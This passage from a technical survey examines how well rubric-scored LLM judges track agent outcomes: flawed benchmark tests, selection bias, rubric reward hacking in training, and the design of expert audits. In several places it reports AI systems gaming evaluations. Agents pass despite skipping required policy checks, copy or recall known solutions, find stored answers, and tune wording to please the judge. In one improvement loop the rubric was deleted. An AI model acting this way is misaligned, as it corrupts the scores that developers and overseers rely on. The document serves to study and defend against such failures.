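| Experts rank failed runs on the same task without knowing which agent produced them | Their order differs from the judge's | Their order is similar to the judge's |
| Experts check the criterion verdicts | The judge wrongly passes more criteria for favored agents | Its error rates are similar for all agents |
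| An editor changes a run's wording and layout but keeps the analysis, and the judge scores it again | The score changes | The score stays about the same |
| Another agent continues from each failed run | High-scoring failures are no easier to complete | High-scoring failures are easier to complete |

Gerek and colleagues propose the first check for code, in which experts rank patches by how close they are to a finished solution. This tests the ranking directly, but experts can have style preferences too, so they would need instructions to judge only how much work remains.

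A rubric can rank agents unfairly even when the judge marks every criterion correctly, because the criteria may favor one way of working. Gerek and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write their rubrics, and all eight of the most successful systems in their study used Claude models. If Sonnet wrote criteria that suit Claude's usual approach to a fix, those systems could have had an unfair advantage. To test for this, experts would have to decide which criteria the task requires, as well as checking the judge's verdicts, and another model could write a second set of rubrics for the same patches.

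## When the score and the outcome disagree, which is wrong?

The outcome can be wrong, although the comparisons so far have treated it as correct. People write the tests, answer keys and expected database states that decide outcomes, and they make mistakes. If a patch scores 0.95 and fails its tests, the rubric may be too generous or the tests may be faulty. The evaluator has to go back to the task to find out which.

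### Errors in outcome graders

Both main coding studies took their pass/fail labels from SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems, three engineers to each, and keeping 500. Even so, many faulty tasks remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. They found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks:

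| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests accept only one way of writing the solution | 35.5% | A task asks for type hints to appear in diagrams. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution without that name fails. |
| The tests check for things the description leaves out | 18.8% | A task describes one bug in a number-theory function. The tests also cover two other bugs that the original programmer fixed at the same time. |
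| Other | 5.1% | |

This rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests are one reason a strong model fails. If the reviewers were right, at least about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are faulty. The tests for the 362 tasks outside the audit must accept at least one solution, since o3 consistently solved those tasks, but they may reject others. They may also accept broken patches, a fault that an audit of failed tasks is unlikely to find.

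OpenAI also audited SWE-Bench Pro, the newer benchmark it had recommended. In July 2026, its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. The estimate covers all the public tasks because an automatic filter screened every one before people and agents reviewed the 286 it flagged. On 9.4% of all tasks, the main fault engineers chose most often was tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The agent-assisted review put that figure at 4.1%.

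Fixed answer keys have a similar weakness. Diks and colleagues acknowledge that the keys in SpatialBench-Long and scBench-Long reject some valid conclusions they hadn't anticipated. Agents on SpatialBench-Long also lost credit for giving an accepted answer under another name. Nobody has counted how many of the failures on either benchmark were valid answers.

Im compared the final-state check in tau2-bench with human labels and estimated that it wrongly passed 7.0% of all runs and wrongly failed 11.2%. People judged 56.8% of runs correct, so the check failed about one in five of the correct runs and passed about one in six of the incorrect ones.

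*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identified seven airline tasks, out of 50, in which the policy allows more than one right answer. A later release, tau3-bench, revised 29 airline tasks, including all seven, but left the policy unchanged. Two of its tasks depend on the same policy clause, but the agent is expected to allow a workaround in one and refuse it in the other.

### Four combinations of score and outcome

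| | Run passes | Run fails |
|---|---|---|
| **High score** | The agent did the task. Or the pass was lucky or improper, and the rubric missed it too. | The agent did most of the work but got something essential wrong. The judge gave too much credit or missed a defect. The rubric left out a requirement. The test or answer key rejected a valid solution. |
| **Low score** | A criterion was too specific, or the judge misread the work. Or the rubric caught a defect that the tests missed, or a lucky or improper pass. | The agent failed the task. Or it found a valid solution that both the rubric and the grader rejected. |

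In the coding study by Gerek and colleagues, 645 failing patches (17.9%) scored at least as high as the average passing patch, and 289 passing patches (7.8%) scored no higher than the average failing one. The researchers examined four tasks in detail, which shows how disagreements arise but not how common each cause is.

### High scores on failing patches

One of the four tasks concerns a date-entry form in Django, a Python framework for building websites. The form crashes if someone enters an enormous year. Django already had code that caught other invalid dates and returned the user's entry as text, and thirteen of the fifteen systems extended that code to catch this error. Their patches stop the crash and return "9223372036854775808-12-1" for an oversized year.

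The accepted solution returns "0-0-0" instead, and the tests check for exactly that text, which does not appear in the task description. All fifteen systems failed. Of the thirteen similar patches, nine scored 1.0 on the rubric and four scored 0.909, so this task accounts for 13 of the 645 high-scoring failures.

Here the scores are more informative than the test result, because the patches fix the reported problem. But the rubric is also flawed, because two of its criteria, worth 5 of the 22 points, require the form to return the user's entry as text, which the description didn't ask for. The accepted solution scores only 0.773 because it returns a different value, which the description didn't ask for either.

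In another task, the tests were right. The system had to make Astropy, an astronomy library, accept a second type of text data. One patch made the requested changes but also left a stray piece of code in another file, which stopped the program from loading. The patch still scored 0.943. The judge could see the broken line, but no criterion covered whether the code was valid Python. An automatic syntax check would have caught the error without running any tests.

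### Low scores on passing patches

A third task involves how Django groups database records to calculate totals. Django was adding a table's default sorting fields to the grouping, which could split the totals, and the task was to stop this. One patch also dropped sorting fields that a programmer had explicitly requested, which should have stayed. The tests covered only the default fields, so the patch passed.

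The rubric had a criterion for the explicit fields, and the judge correctly marked it as not met. The patch scored 0.083, against 0.958 for the accepted solution. But most of that gap has nothing to do with the real defect, as a recalculation from the published verdicts shows:

| Version of the score | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As the judge marked it | 2/24 | 0.083 |
| With credit for three criteria that the patch arguably meets | 9/24 | 0.375 |
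| Also without two criteria that require the accepted solution's method | 9/18 | 0.50 |

The rubric therefore caught a real defect that the tests missed, but the score made the patch look much worse than it was. An engineer would learn more from the verdict on that one criterion than from the total.

Sometimes the judge misreads the work. The fourth task needs a one-line change to a default file permission, and twelve systems made effectively the same change. Five of their patches scored 0.76 or more, and the other seven scored 0.24 or less. Four criteria, worth 11 of the 21 points, depend only on that line. The judge marked all four as met for the five high-scoring patches and none for the other seven, which accounts for a difference of 0.52 in the score.

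Raghavendra and colleagues, who studied rubrics for choosing patches, examined why some patches passed the tests but received low rubric scores. They asked GPT-5 whether each rubric failure on 100 tasks raised a useful point. For patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7, GPT-5 labeled 54% of the rubric failures useful, mostly because the patch missed the root cause or an unusual case. It labeled the other 46% unhelpful, for reasons such as criteria that were too specific or repeated one another.

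GPT-5 had also judged the criteria, although for the labeling it could see the tests and the accepted solution. If it misunderstood a patch the first time, it may have made the same mistake again. The 54% is therefore a rough estimate until engineers check the labels.

### Lucky and improper passes

A run can reach the right result even if the agent skipped a required step. Suppose an airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and a customer asks its agent to cancel a booking he says he made that morning. The agent cancels without looking up the booking date, and the customer is telling the truth. The final database is correct, so the run passes, but the agent would have done the same for a customer who lied.

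Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, measured how often agents reach the correct final state despite skipping a lookup that the policy requires, using a corrected version of the airline tasks. They used a tool that turns the written policy into code, which shows what information an agent must look up before each change to the database. They searched each run for that lookup or an equivalent one. Across six models, the agent had skipped a required lookup in 8% to 17% of runs that changed the database and ended in the correct state.

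Other studies count different things as violations and get very different rates. *PolicyGuide* (2026) counts database changes instead of runs and covers two systems designed to make agents follow policy. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had GPT-5 check runs by three models on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. *Willful Disobedience* also checks whether the agent obeyed formal instructions about how to work.

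| Study | What counts as a violation | How often it occurred when the run passed |
|---|---|---|
| Rabinovich and colleagues | Changing the database without a required lookup | 8–17% of runs with a change |
| *PolicyGuide* | The same, on 40 retail tasks | 35% and 47% of changes, for the two systems |
| Cao and colleagues | Breaking policy, misinforming the customer, or ignoring a preference or question | 27–78% of runs, depending on the model |
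| *Willful Disobedience* | Any breach of procedure | 83% of runs (48 of 58) |

The last figure is high partly because it includes minor breaches. The instructions told the agent not to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message, and breaches of that rule accounted for 449 of the 723 violations in all 140 of that model's runs, including failed ones. The figures from Cao and colleagues also depend on how strict GPT-5 is. Im found that a strong judge with the policy in view can fail runs that people consider correct. Cao and colleagues reviewed 131 cases by hand and found real violations, but also faults in the benchmark, including runs that succeeded by accident because of how the simulated customer behaved.

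If a rubric has a criterion for checking the booking date, an agent that skips this step gets a lower score even when the run passes the database check. Neither result is wrong, because the database check shows that this customer got the right result and the rubric score shows that the agent didn't follow the procedure. An evaluator who wants to know whether the agent is safe to release needs both.

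Coding agents can also pass because they have already seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django. On SWE-Bench Pro, some models copied solutions from the projects' version history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. These patches may be good code, and a judge scoring only the patch would be right to rate them highly. The passes are misleading only as evidence of how the agent would do on new problems.

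### When labels are wrong at random

Random errors in the outcomes make a score look less valid than it is. Suppose a judge gives the right pass/fail verdict on 90% of runs, and the outcome grader is also right on 90%, with independent errors. They agree when both are right (81%) or both are wrong (1%), so the judge appears to be 82% accurate.

The AUC shrinks in a similar way. Let a be the share of recorded passes that are really failures, and b the share of recorded failures that are really successes. If the errors have nothing to do with the scores, then

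measured AUC = 0.5 + (true AUC − 0.5) × (1 − a − b)

With a true AUC of 0.90 and 10% errors in each group, the measured AUC is 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.80, or 0.82.

Im's error rates for tau2-bench imply that a is about 13% and b about 24%. A score that matched the human labels perfectly would then have a measured AUC of about 0.82. If the same rates applied to GAUGE, which used the same benchmark, the supervisor judge's measured AUC of 0.73 would correspond to a true AUC of about 0.86. This is a rough illustration, because Im's rates come from 120 labeled runs by different agents, and the errors may not be random.

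When few runs pass, wrong rejections have little effect on the AUC. Suppose the SpatialBench-Long answer keys had rejected as many valid conclusions as they accepted, so that 47 of the 745 recorded failures were really successes. If those runs had the same distribution of scores as the recorded passes, the true AUC would be about 0.81 instead of 0.79. The calibration curve would change much more, with the success rate in the top tenth of scores doubling from 34% to about 68%.

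Wrong passes affect the AUC much more here because each one is a bigger share of a small group. If 12 of the 47 recorded passes were lucky guesses with scores typical of failures, the true AUC would be about 0.89.

### When the rubric and the grader share a flaw

If the rubric and the outcome grader make the same mistakes, the score looks more valid than it is. Suppose that the tests and the rubric both favor patches that resemble the accepted solution:

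| Patches | Number | Test result | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, similar to the accepted solution | 40 | pass | 0.9 |
| Correct, written differently | 20 | fail | 0.4 |
| Incorrect | 40 | fail | 0.6 |

Every patch that passes the tests scores higher than every patch that fails them, so the measured AUC is 1. But 60 patches are actually correct, and 20 of them score below all the incorrect ones, so the true AUC is 40/60, or 0.67. Adding more patches of the same kinds wouldn't reveal the problem, because the rubric and the tests would still agree.

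The coding data show signs of this flaw. Passing patches that resembled the accepted solution scored 0.872 on average, compared with 0.777 for those written differently. The OpenAI audit shows that many tests on the same benchmark also reject correct solutions written differently. A good but unusual patch can therefore fail the tests and get a low score. On the date-form task, by contrast, the rubric gave full marks to patches that the tests rejected. Without correct labels for a representative sample, we can't tell whether the measured AUC for code is too high or too low.

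Tuning a rubric on test results can create the same problem. Gerek and colleagues tuned their rubric writer's instructions this way, and they warn that doing so can make the rubric writer reproduce the mistakes of imperfect tests. Their good AUC on tasks left out of the tuning doesn't rule this out, because the tests for those tasks may have the same kinds of faults.

In the biology benchmarks, the same researchers wrote the tasks and the rubrics. If they overlooked a valid way to interpret the data, a run that used it would be marked wrong under the answer key and might also lose rubric points for the steps that led there. A correct analysis could then have both a failing outcome and a low score.

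## Does the score stay valid when agents are selected or trained on it?

Most of the agreement figures so far come from runs that were not selected for their scores. But developers also use scores to keep the highest-scoring of several attempts, choose which version of an agent to release, or train a model to do more of whatever scores well. A run can score highest because it is good or because the judge overrated it, so overrated runs are more common among selected runs than among ordinary ones.

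### Why the winner is overrated

Suppose an agent makes 16 attempts at the well task. The attempts' true quality and the judge's errors each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the errors average zero and are independent of quality. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.10² + 0.10²), or about 0.141. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring attempt scores about 0.25 above the average attempt.

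Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average each accounts for half of that lead. The winner is 0.125 better than the average attempt, and the judge has overrated it by another 0.125, although the judge's average error over all 16 attempts is zero. In general,

real share of the lead = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the winner's average overestimate as

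overestimate = SD of error × √(1 − real share) × m

where m is the 1.77 for 16 attempts. More attempts make the winner better and also more overrated:

| Attempts | Winner's lead in score | Lead in true quality | Lead with a perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.146 | 0.073 | 0.103 |
| 16 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.177 |
| 100 | 0.355 | 0.177 | 0.251 |

Choosing by score is still worthwhile here, since it achieves 71% of the gain in quality that a perfect chooser would. The benefit is smaller when the attempts are closer in quality. If the standard deviation of quality were 0.05 instead of 0.10, only a fifth of the winner's lead in score would reflect better quality.

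A judge can agree well with the truth overall and still choose badly among answers to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 graded four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its grades had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the top-graded answer achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that always choosing the best answer would have achieved. Most of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which can inflate a correlation just as differences between tasks can inflate a pooled AUC. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different grades, so two-thirds of the pairs of answers were tied.

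When GPT-5 compared two answers directly, ties nearly disappeared, and the share of the possible gain achieved rose from 21% to 61%. The improvement was less consistent with four answers. These results are for overall grades of short answers, so the figures may not carry over to rubric scores.

### Choosing among sixteen patches

Rubrics did better when Raghavendra and colleagues used them to choose among 16 patches for each coding issue. Their full comparison shows how often the patch chosen by each method passed its tests:

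| Method of choosing | Patches from Qwen3-32B | Patches from Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| The patch most similar to the other 15 | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by a model | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a model's own patch | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| A judge's estimate that the patch is correct | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric score | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect chooser | 51.4% | 65.6% |

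For Qwen3-Coder, the rubric achieved 56% of the possible gain, slightly less than for Qwen3-32B. When at least one of the 16 patches worked, the rubric ranked a working patch first 79% of the time for Qwen3-32B and 83% for Qwen3-Coder. A random choice would have picked a working patch 44% and 60% of the time, respectively.

A larger set of candidates gives the judge more chances to overrate a bad one. If a judge ranks a good run above any given bad one 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it ranks the good run above all five bad ones in a set of six only 59% of the time. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents were less accurate at finding the one sound run among several flawed ones than at comparing two runs.

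### Keeping whatever scores better

Some systems repeat the selection many times. A model rewrites an agent's instructions, an evaluator scores the new version on a small set of tasks, and the system keeps it if the score goes up. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, ran such loops on tasks with fixed answers, including school mathematics and sorting questions by type. They compared the final version's accuracy on the selection questions with its accuracy on 600 others:

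| Questions used for selection | Accuracy overstated by |
|---|---|
| 16 | 13 to 20 points |
| 256 | 1 to 5 points |

No judge was involved, so the overstatement came entirely from repeatedly selecting versions on the same few questions. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of the proposed versions were real improvements, so there were many chances to keep one that had scored well by chance. A biased judge would add its own errors.

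A judge with consistent preferences gives the loop something else to learn. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running such loops on ten sets of test cases, nine on legal and commercial documents and one on code quality. Wahi recorded eleven kinds of failure, in four groups:

- **Judge bias:** for example, high marks for tidy code with serious faults
- **Faulty scoring software:** in one case, the loop deleted the judge's rubric, the software replaced the unreadable replies with a middling grade, and the measured error went down
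- **Wrong answer keys:** a mislabeled case led the loop to remove correct tax rules from an agent's instructions
- **Gaming the score:** agents found stored answers, or learned to word their explanations the way the judge preferred

In one case that Wahi reports, the share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent became no better at finding defects. In another, an agent passed all 47 contract cases when it had access to stored answers, but only 68.1% of them without that access. Wahi's evidence comes from one company's systems, with mostly small test sets and single runs, so it shows that these failures happen but not how often.

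### Why train on rubric scores?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task several times, and training makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. A common method measures each attempt against its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

A model learns nothing from a pass/fail reward when every attempt in a group fails, because all the scores are equal. If an agent passes 5% of its attempts, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain no pass (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Rubric scores usually differ even among failures, so the model can still learn from most groups. For this reason, *TRCA* (2026) uses rubrics to reward individual steps.

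The extra information can improve real outcomes. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, without showing it any outcomes. A model wrote new rubrics as the agent improved, and the method divided each run's score among the steps responsible for it. Task success rose by 15.9 percentage points, 5.3 more than with a reward based on the true outcome. The agent also scored 5.3 points higher than the untrained model on tau-bench, a customer-service test it hadn't trained on.

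Xie and colleagues had more mixed results with their research agent QUEST. Reinforcement learning greatly raised the scores judges gave its reports but slightly lowered its accuracy on two tests with fixed answers. They suggest that training for research and readable reports weakened the model's general reasoning.

In a small experiment, Rao and Callison-Burch trained a model to follow complex instructions. Its average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 on 81 prompts, but they had used those prompts to pick the best of ten saved versions, so part of the gain may be luck. When a second judge graded new answers, the gain was 0.023 and not statistically significant.

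### When the score rises and the work gets worse

If the judge's errors are independent of quality, as in the example of 16 attempts, choosing by score still improves the work on average. Training on the score can have a worse result than selection because it changes what the model produces. If the judge consistently overrates some kind of answer, the model learns to produce more of that kind, even if quality falls.

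When training compares each attempt's score with the group average, one wrong verdict can change whether an attempt becomes more or less likely. Suppose four attempts score 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65, but 0.15 of the last score was for something the agent didn't do. The last attempt is above the average, so training makes it more likely. With its correct score of 0.50, it would have been below the average, and training would have made it less likely.

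In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested how often judges give this kind of credit by deleting the content that a criterion required from 1,000 answers, mostly to medical questions. GPT-4o-mini still marked the criterion as met in 82.0% of the cases where it had done so before the deletion, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When a model was trained on these judges' scores, its reward rose while a panel of three stronger judges gave it lower scores.

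Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, followed such errors through training. At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had only just begun to mark as met, and counted those that all three judges on a stronger panel rejected:

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
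| GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, a growing share of the apparent progress was therefore false. The stronger judge made far fewer errors, but the trained model still got worse in ways the rubric didn't cover. On medical questions, the panel of three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, relevant and concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% went to checking whether they were correct or avoided a fault.

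*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) places more of the blame on adding up criteria separately, which lets a model make up for a missed decision with easier points. The study trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics and then scored it in two ways, on rubrics like those used in training and on separate criteria that physicians had written. The training reward changed, but the underlying criteria stayed the same:

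| Training reward | Score on similar rubrics | Score on physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups of criteria, each counted only if all are met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall grade for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups that also name serious failures | 35.0 | 36.8 |

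Better ways of combining the rubrics' criteria recovered 32% to 38% of the loss on the physicians' criteria. The remaining loss is consistent with Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the rubrics leave out too much. A model judge applied the physicians' criteria, so clinicians would still need to confirm the size of the loss. In similar tests, the weighted sum lowered scores on the independent criteria in science and dialogue but raised them in writing.

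Most of these training studies used single answers from fairly small models. A judge has more to misread in a long agent run, but a program can more often check the final result.

### What the defenses achieve

**Held-out judges.** A judge that plays no part in training can show when to stop. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade it every 20 steps. On medical questions, Claude's scores peaked near step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising. The researchers also tried ignoring a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them. These are Claude's scores:

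| Criteria used at each step | Medical: peak | Medical: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About half, chosen at random | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline, but stopping training near the peak would have helped more. In science, the ordinary model at its peak was 10 points better than the model trained with dropped criteria was later in training. Each peak is partly luck, because it is the best of about 30 measurements. A developer who stops at the peak has also used the held-out judge's scores to choose the model, and so needs new prompts to measure the final result.

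Claude cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so the researchers used it only for periodic checks. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require another judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without it. This gap stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

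For the self-improvement loops, Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Wahi reports that one loop raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 cases used for improvement and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases, and considers this good evidence of real progress. But the held-out gain is a net gain of two cases, and rerunning an unchanged test could change the result by one case.

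The judge has less influence if a run must first reach the right result. *LongTraceRL* (2026) gives rubric credit only to runs with a correct answer. When the researchers gave that credit to every run, the training reward ended higher, but the average benchmark score was 57.1 instead of 59.0.

Outcomes can also improve the rubric before training starts. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) adjusted the weights of coding rubrics to match test results. On new pairs of attempts, the adjusted rubrics ranked the better attempt higher 72.9% of the time, up from 66.4%.

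Wahi's loop uses fixed rules that a model's approval can't override. They reject a change if, for example, it lowers the pass rate or tells the agent to read files. Wahi also plants a case that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is a sign that the answers have leaked. Wahi reports that the rules blocked or reversed 13 changes in about 50 rounds. That count includes the deletion of the rubric, but according to the same paper, the early system had accepted that change until a person noticed.

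**Revised rubrics.** Fan and Yoon rewrite unclear criteria during training and keep a revision only if it makes the judge agree more closely with reference verdicts on held-out cases. They also give credit only when the required content is present and supported, and they test whether a separate small model can answer factual questions from the response alone. Together, these changes raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, by 6.0 to 20.4 points over training with a fixed rubric and judge.

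Showing the judge a reference answer, as Xie and colleagues do with a report, can spread out scores that would otherwise bunch near the maximum. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the reward most needs to be accurate among the best answers, because training reinforces those answers. A reference helps with this only if it is good enough to show the differences between strong answers, and the judge can still overrate the same features even with a reference.

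## When are expert audits needed, and how should they be drawn?

The safeguards against gaming a score depend on trusted verdicts, such as physicians' criteria or held-out cases with correct labels. People have to supply those verdicts when no program can. In an expert audit, qualified people grade a sample of runs, and the evaluator compares their verdicts with the judge's. Experts are slow and expensive, so the evaluator has to decide when to audit and which runs to include.

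### Conditions that call for experts

Expert audits are most clearly needed for work without an outcome grader, because experts' verdicts are then the only standard for checking the judge. Some audits are still needed when there is an outcome grader, since tests and answer keys can be faulty too.

Audits also go out of date. Bodhwani and colleagues, who studied customer-service agents in GAUGE, recommend repeating the check when the judge, the simulated customer or the mix of agents changes, or when comparing agents of nearly equal quality, instead of on fixed dates. Their check relies on a benchmark's outcome grader, so experts would have to grade the outcomes of tasks without one.

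New tasks are a reason to check a judge again, because the same rating can go with a very different failure rate. Among conversations that GAUGE's judge in the customer's role rated 5 or higher, 24.1% of those in the online shop had failed, compared with 62.1% of those at the airline. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (2026) reports that small changes to the evaluation setup can produce very different verdicts. A new rubric is also a reason to check again, because rewriting the rubric moved a code patch's score by about 0.11 on average.

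Between audits, checking whether each conversation ran to its end is a free way to catch some failures. In the set where Bodhwani and colleagues had damaged an agent on purpose, this check tracked success slightly better than the judge did, with a rank correlation of 0.87 against 0.80. But the damage worked mostly by cutting conversations short. Only 3.5% of the 1,485 failures in the main set were cut short, so the check would have missed almost all of them. It is worth running after every change, but it can't replace an audit.

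Runs with a high score but a failing outcome also need expert review. Diks and colleagues say experts must read the trajectories to tell whether such a run reflects a valid alternative analysis, an over-generous judge, or an ordinary mistake.

An expert can show which of two judges is closer to human judgment only on tasks where the judges disagree. For one of its human studies, *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) therefore used ten tasks on which its rubric judge and a baseline judge disagreed, chosen from 131 that a person with a general machine-learning background could assess. The researchers fixed the selection rule before collecting any rankings. This design compares the judges efficiently, but it can't reveal mistakes that both judges make.

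High stakes are a reason to audit even when nothing has changed, because model judges can be least accurate on the most serious errors. In the voice-agent study by Singh and colleagues, the largest gaps between human and model scores in telecom calls were on two safety measures. The human scores were three to six times as high as the judges', and GPT-5's scores were no closer to them than those of the older GPT-4.1.

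### Declining to rank close agents

A judge's ranking is least reliable when agents have similar success rates, and it is sometimes best not to rank them. Bodhwani and colleagues tested this on the 87 pairs of agents whose success rates differed by less than 0.1. They ranked a pair only if the gap between the two agents' average ratings was larger than their estimate of how much it would vary by chance. The error rate fell from 31% to 14.8%.

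The judge ranked only 31% to 49% of the close pairs, depending on how strict the rule was. The figures for the strictest rule are consistent with 4 errors in 27 ranked pairs. If that count is right, the 95% interval for the error rate is about 6% to 33%, which includes the original 31%. The other 60 pairs would contain 23 of the 27 original errors, so the judge did only a little better than guessing on the pairs it left unranked.

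A leaderboard can show this uncertainty by giving each agent a range of ranks. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, calculate the range from the comparisons that the data support:

best possible rank = 1 + number of agents shown to be better

worst possible rank = number of agents − number shown to be worse

Suppose there are four agents, A, B, C and D, and the data show only that A is better than C and D. Then A ranks first or second, B could rank anywhere from first to fourth, and C and D each rank between second and fourth.

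Experts can settle some of the remaining comparisons, but small differences take a lot of grading. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 80% and 60%, an evaluator needs about 80 graded runs per agent. Detecting the difference between 80% and 75% takes about 1,100 runs per agent. Singh and colleagues' reviewers needed 24 to 36 minutes for each customer call. At that pace, grading enough runs to detect the smaller difference would take roughly 440 to 650 hours per agent. Giving both agents the same tasks reduces the number of runs needed, but confirming a five-point difference still takes a lot of grading time.

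### What a review of unusual runs can show

Diks and colleagues reviewed 75 trajectories from SpatialBench-Long, the tissue-biology benchmark, by hand. They didn't draw them at random. They picked runs to cover six situations:

- passes
- ordinary failures
- failures with a high rubric score
- passes with a low rubric score
- runs on which the judges disagreed strongly
- groups of attempts whose results varied a lot

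The reviewers sorted what they saw into seven kinds of behavior:

| Behavior | Runs |
|---|---|
| Did most of the analysis but chose the wrong final answer | 38 together with the next row |
| Gave some of the right answer, with omissions, wrong names or false additions | |
| Missed important information about the data, such as the swapped labels | 12 |
| Grouped the data by the wrong variable | 10 |
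| Used an unsuitable method for spatial data | 6 |
| Relied on prior knowledge or hints in the answer vocabulary instead of the data | 6 |
| Failed at computation or data handling | 3 |

The 38 is the 75 minus the published counts for the other five behaviors. Runs in the top two rows tended to have high rubric scores, because the agent had done much of the work before it went wrong. Developers can use this breakdown to choose fixes. For example, an agent that groups cells by gene activity when it should use their ancestry needs a different fix from one that analyzes the data well and then picks the wrong answer.

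The reviewers also flagged possible faults in the answer keys, the rubrics and the grading program. The paper doesn't report how many they flagged or how many proved to be real. It also doesn't state how many reviewers examined each run or whether they knew the scores. So the review can't show how often a high-scoring failure was really a success.

Even with those counts, 75 runs chosen partly for being unusual couldn't give an error rate for the benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 runs, 100 of them unusual, and the judge makes a serious error on 40% of the unusual runs and 8% of the others. It makes 40 + 72 = 112 errors, a rate of 11.2%. An expert who reviews 50 runs of each kind finds 20 + 4 = 24 errors, a rate of 24%. The expert's rate is higher, even with every run labeled correctly, because half of the sampled runs are unusual, compared with 10% of the benchmark.

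A selection like this can also miss a bad run if every judge gives it the same high score and no outcome grader contradicts them, because nothing about the run looks unusual. An expert has a fair chance of finding such runs only in a random sample.

### Estimating the success rate from a random audit

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 runs and passes 600 of them. Experts then grade 100 runs drawn at random, without seeing the judge's verdicts:

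| | Experts: success | Experts: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Judge: fail | 3 | 37 | 40 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The judge passed 15 runs that had failed and failed 3 that had succeeded. One way to correct its pass rate uses two error measures. Sensitivity is the share of true successes that the judge passes, here 45/48, or 0.938. Specificity is the share of true failures that it fails, here 37/52, or 0.712. The corrected success rate is

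success rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.60 + 0.712 − 1) / (0.938 + 0.712 − 1), or 0.48. The denominator measures how well the judge distinguishes successes from failures. If it is close to zero, the judge passes both at nearly the same rate, and a small error in either measure causes a large error in the estimate.

A simpler method is to measure how far the judge is off on average and subtract that from its pass rate:

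success rate = judge's pass rate on all runs + average of (expert verdict − judge's verdict) on audited runs

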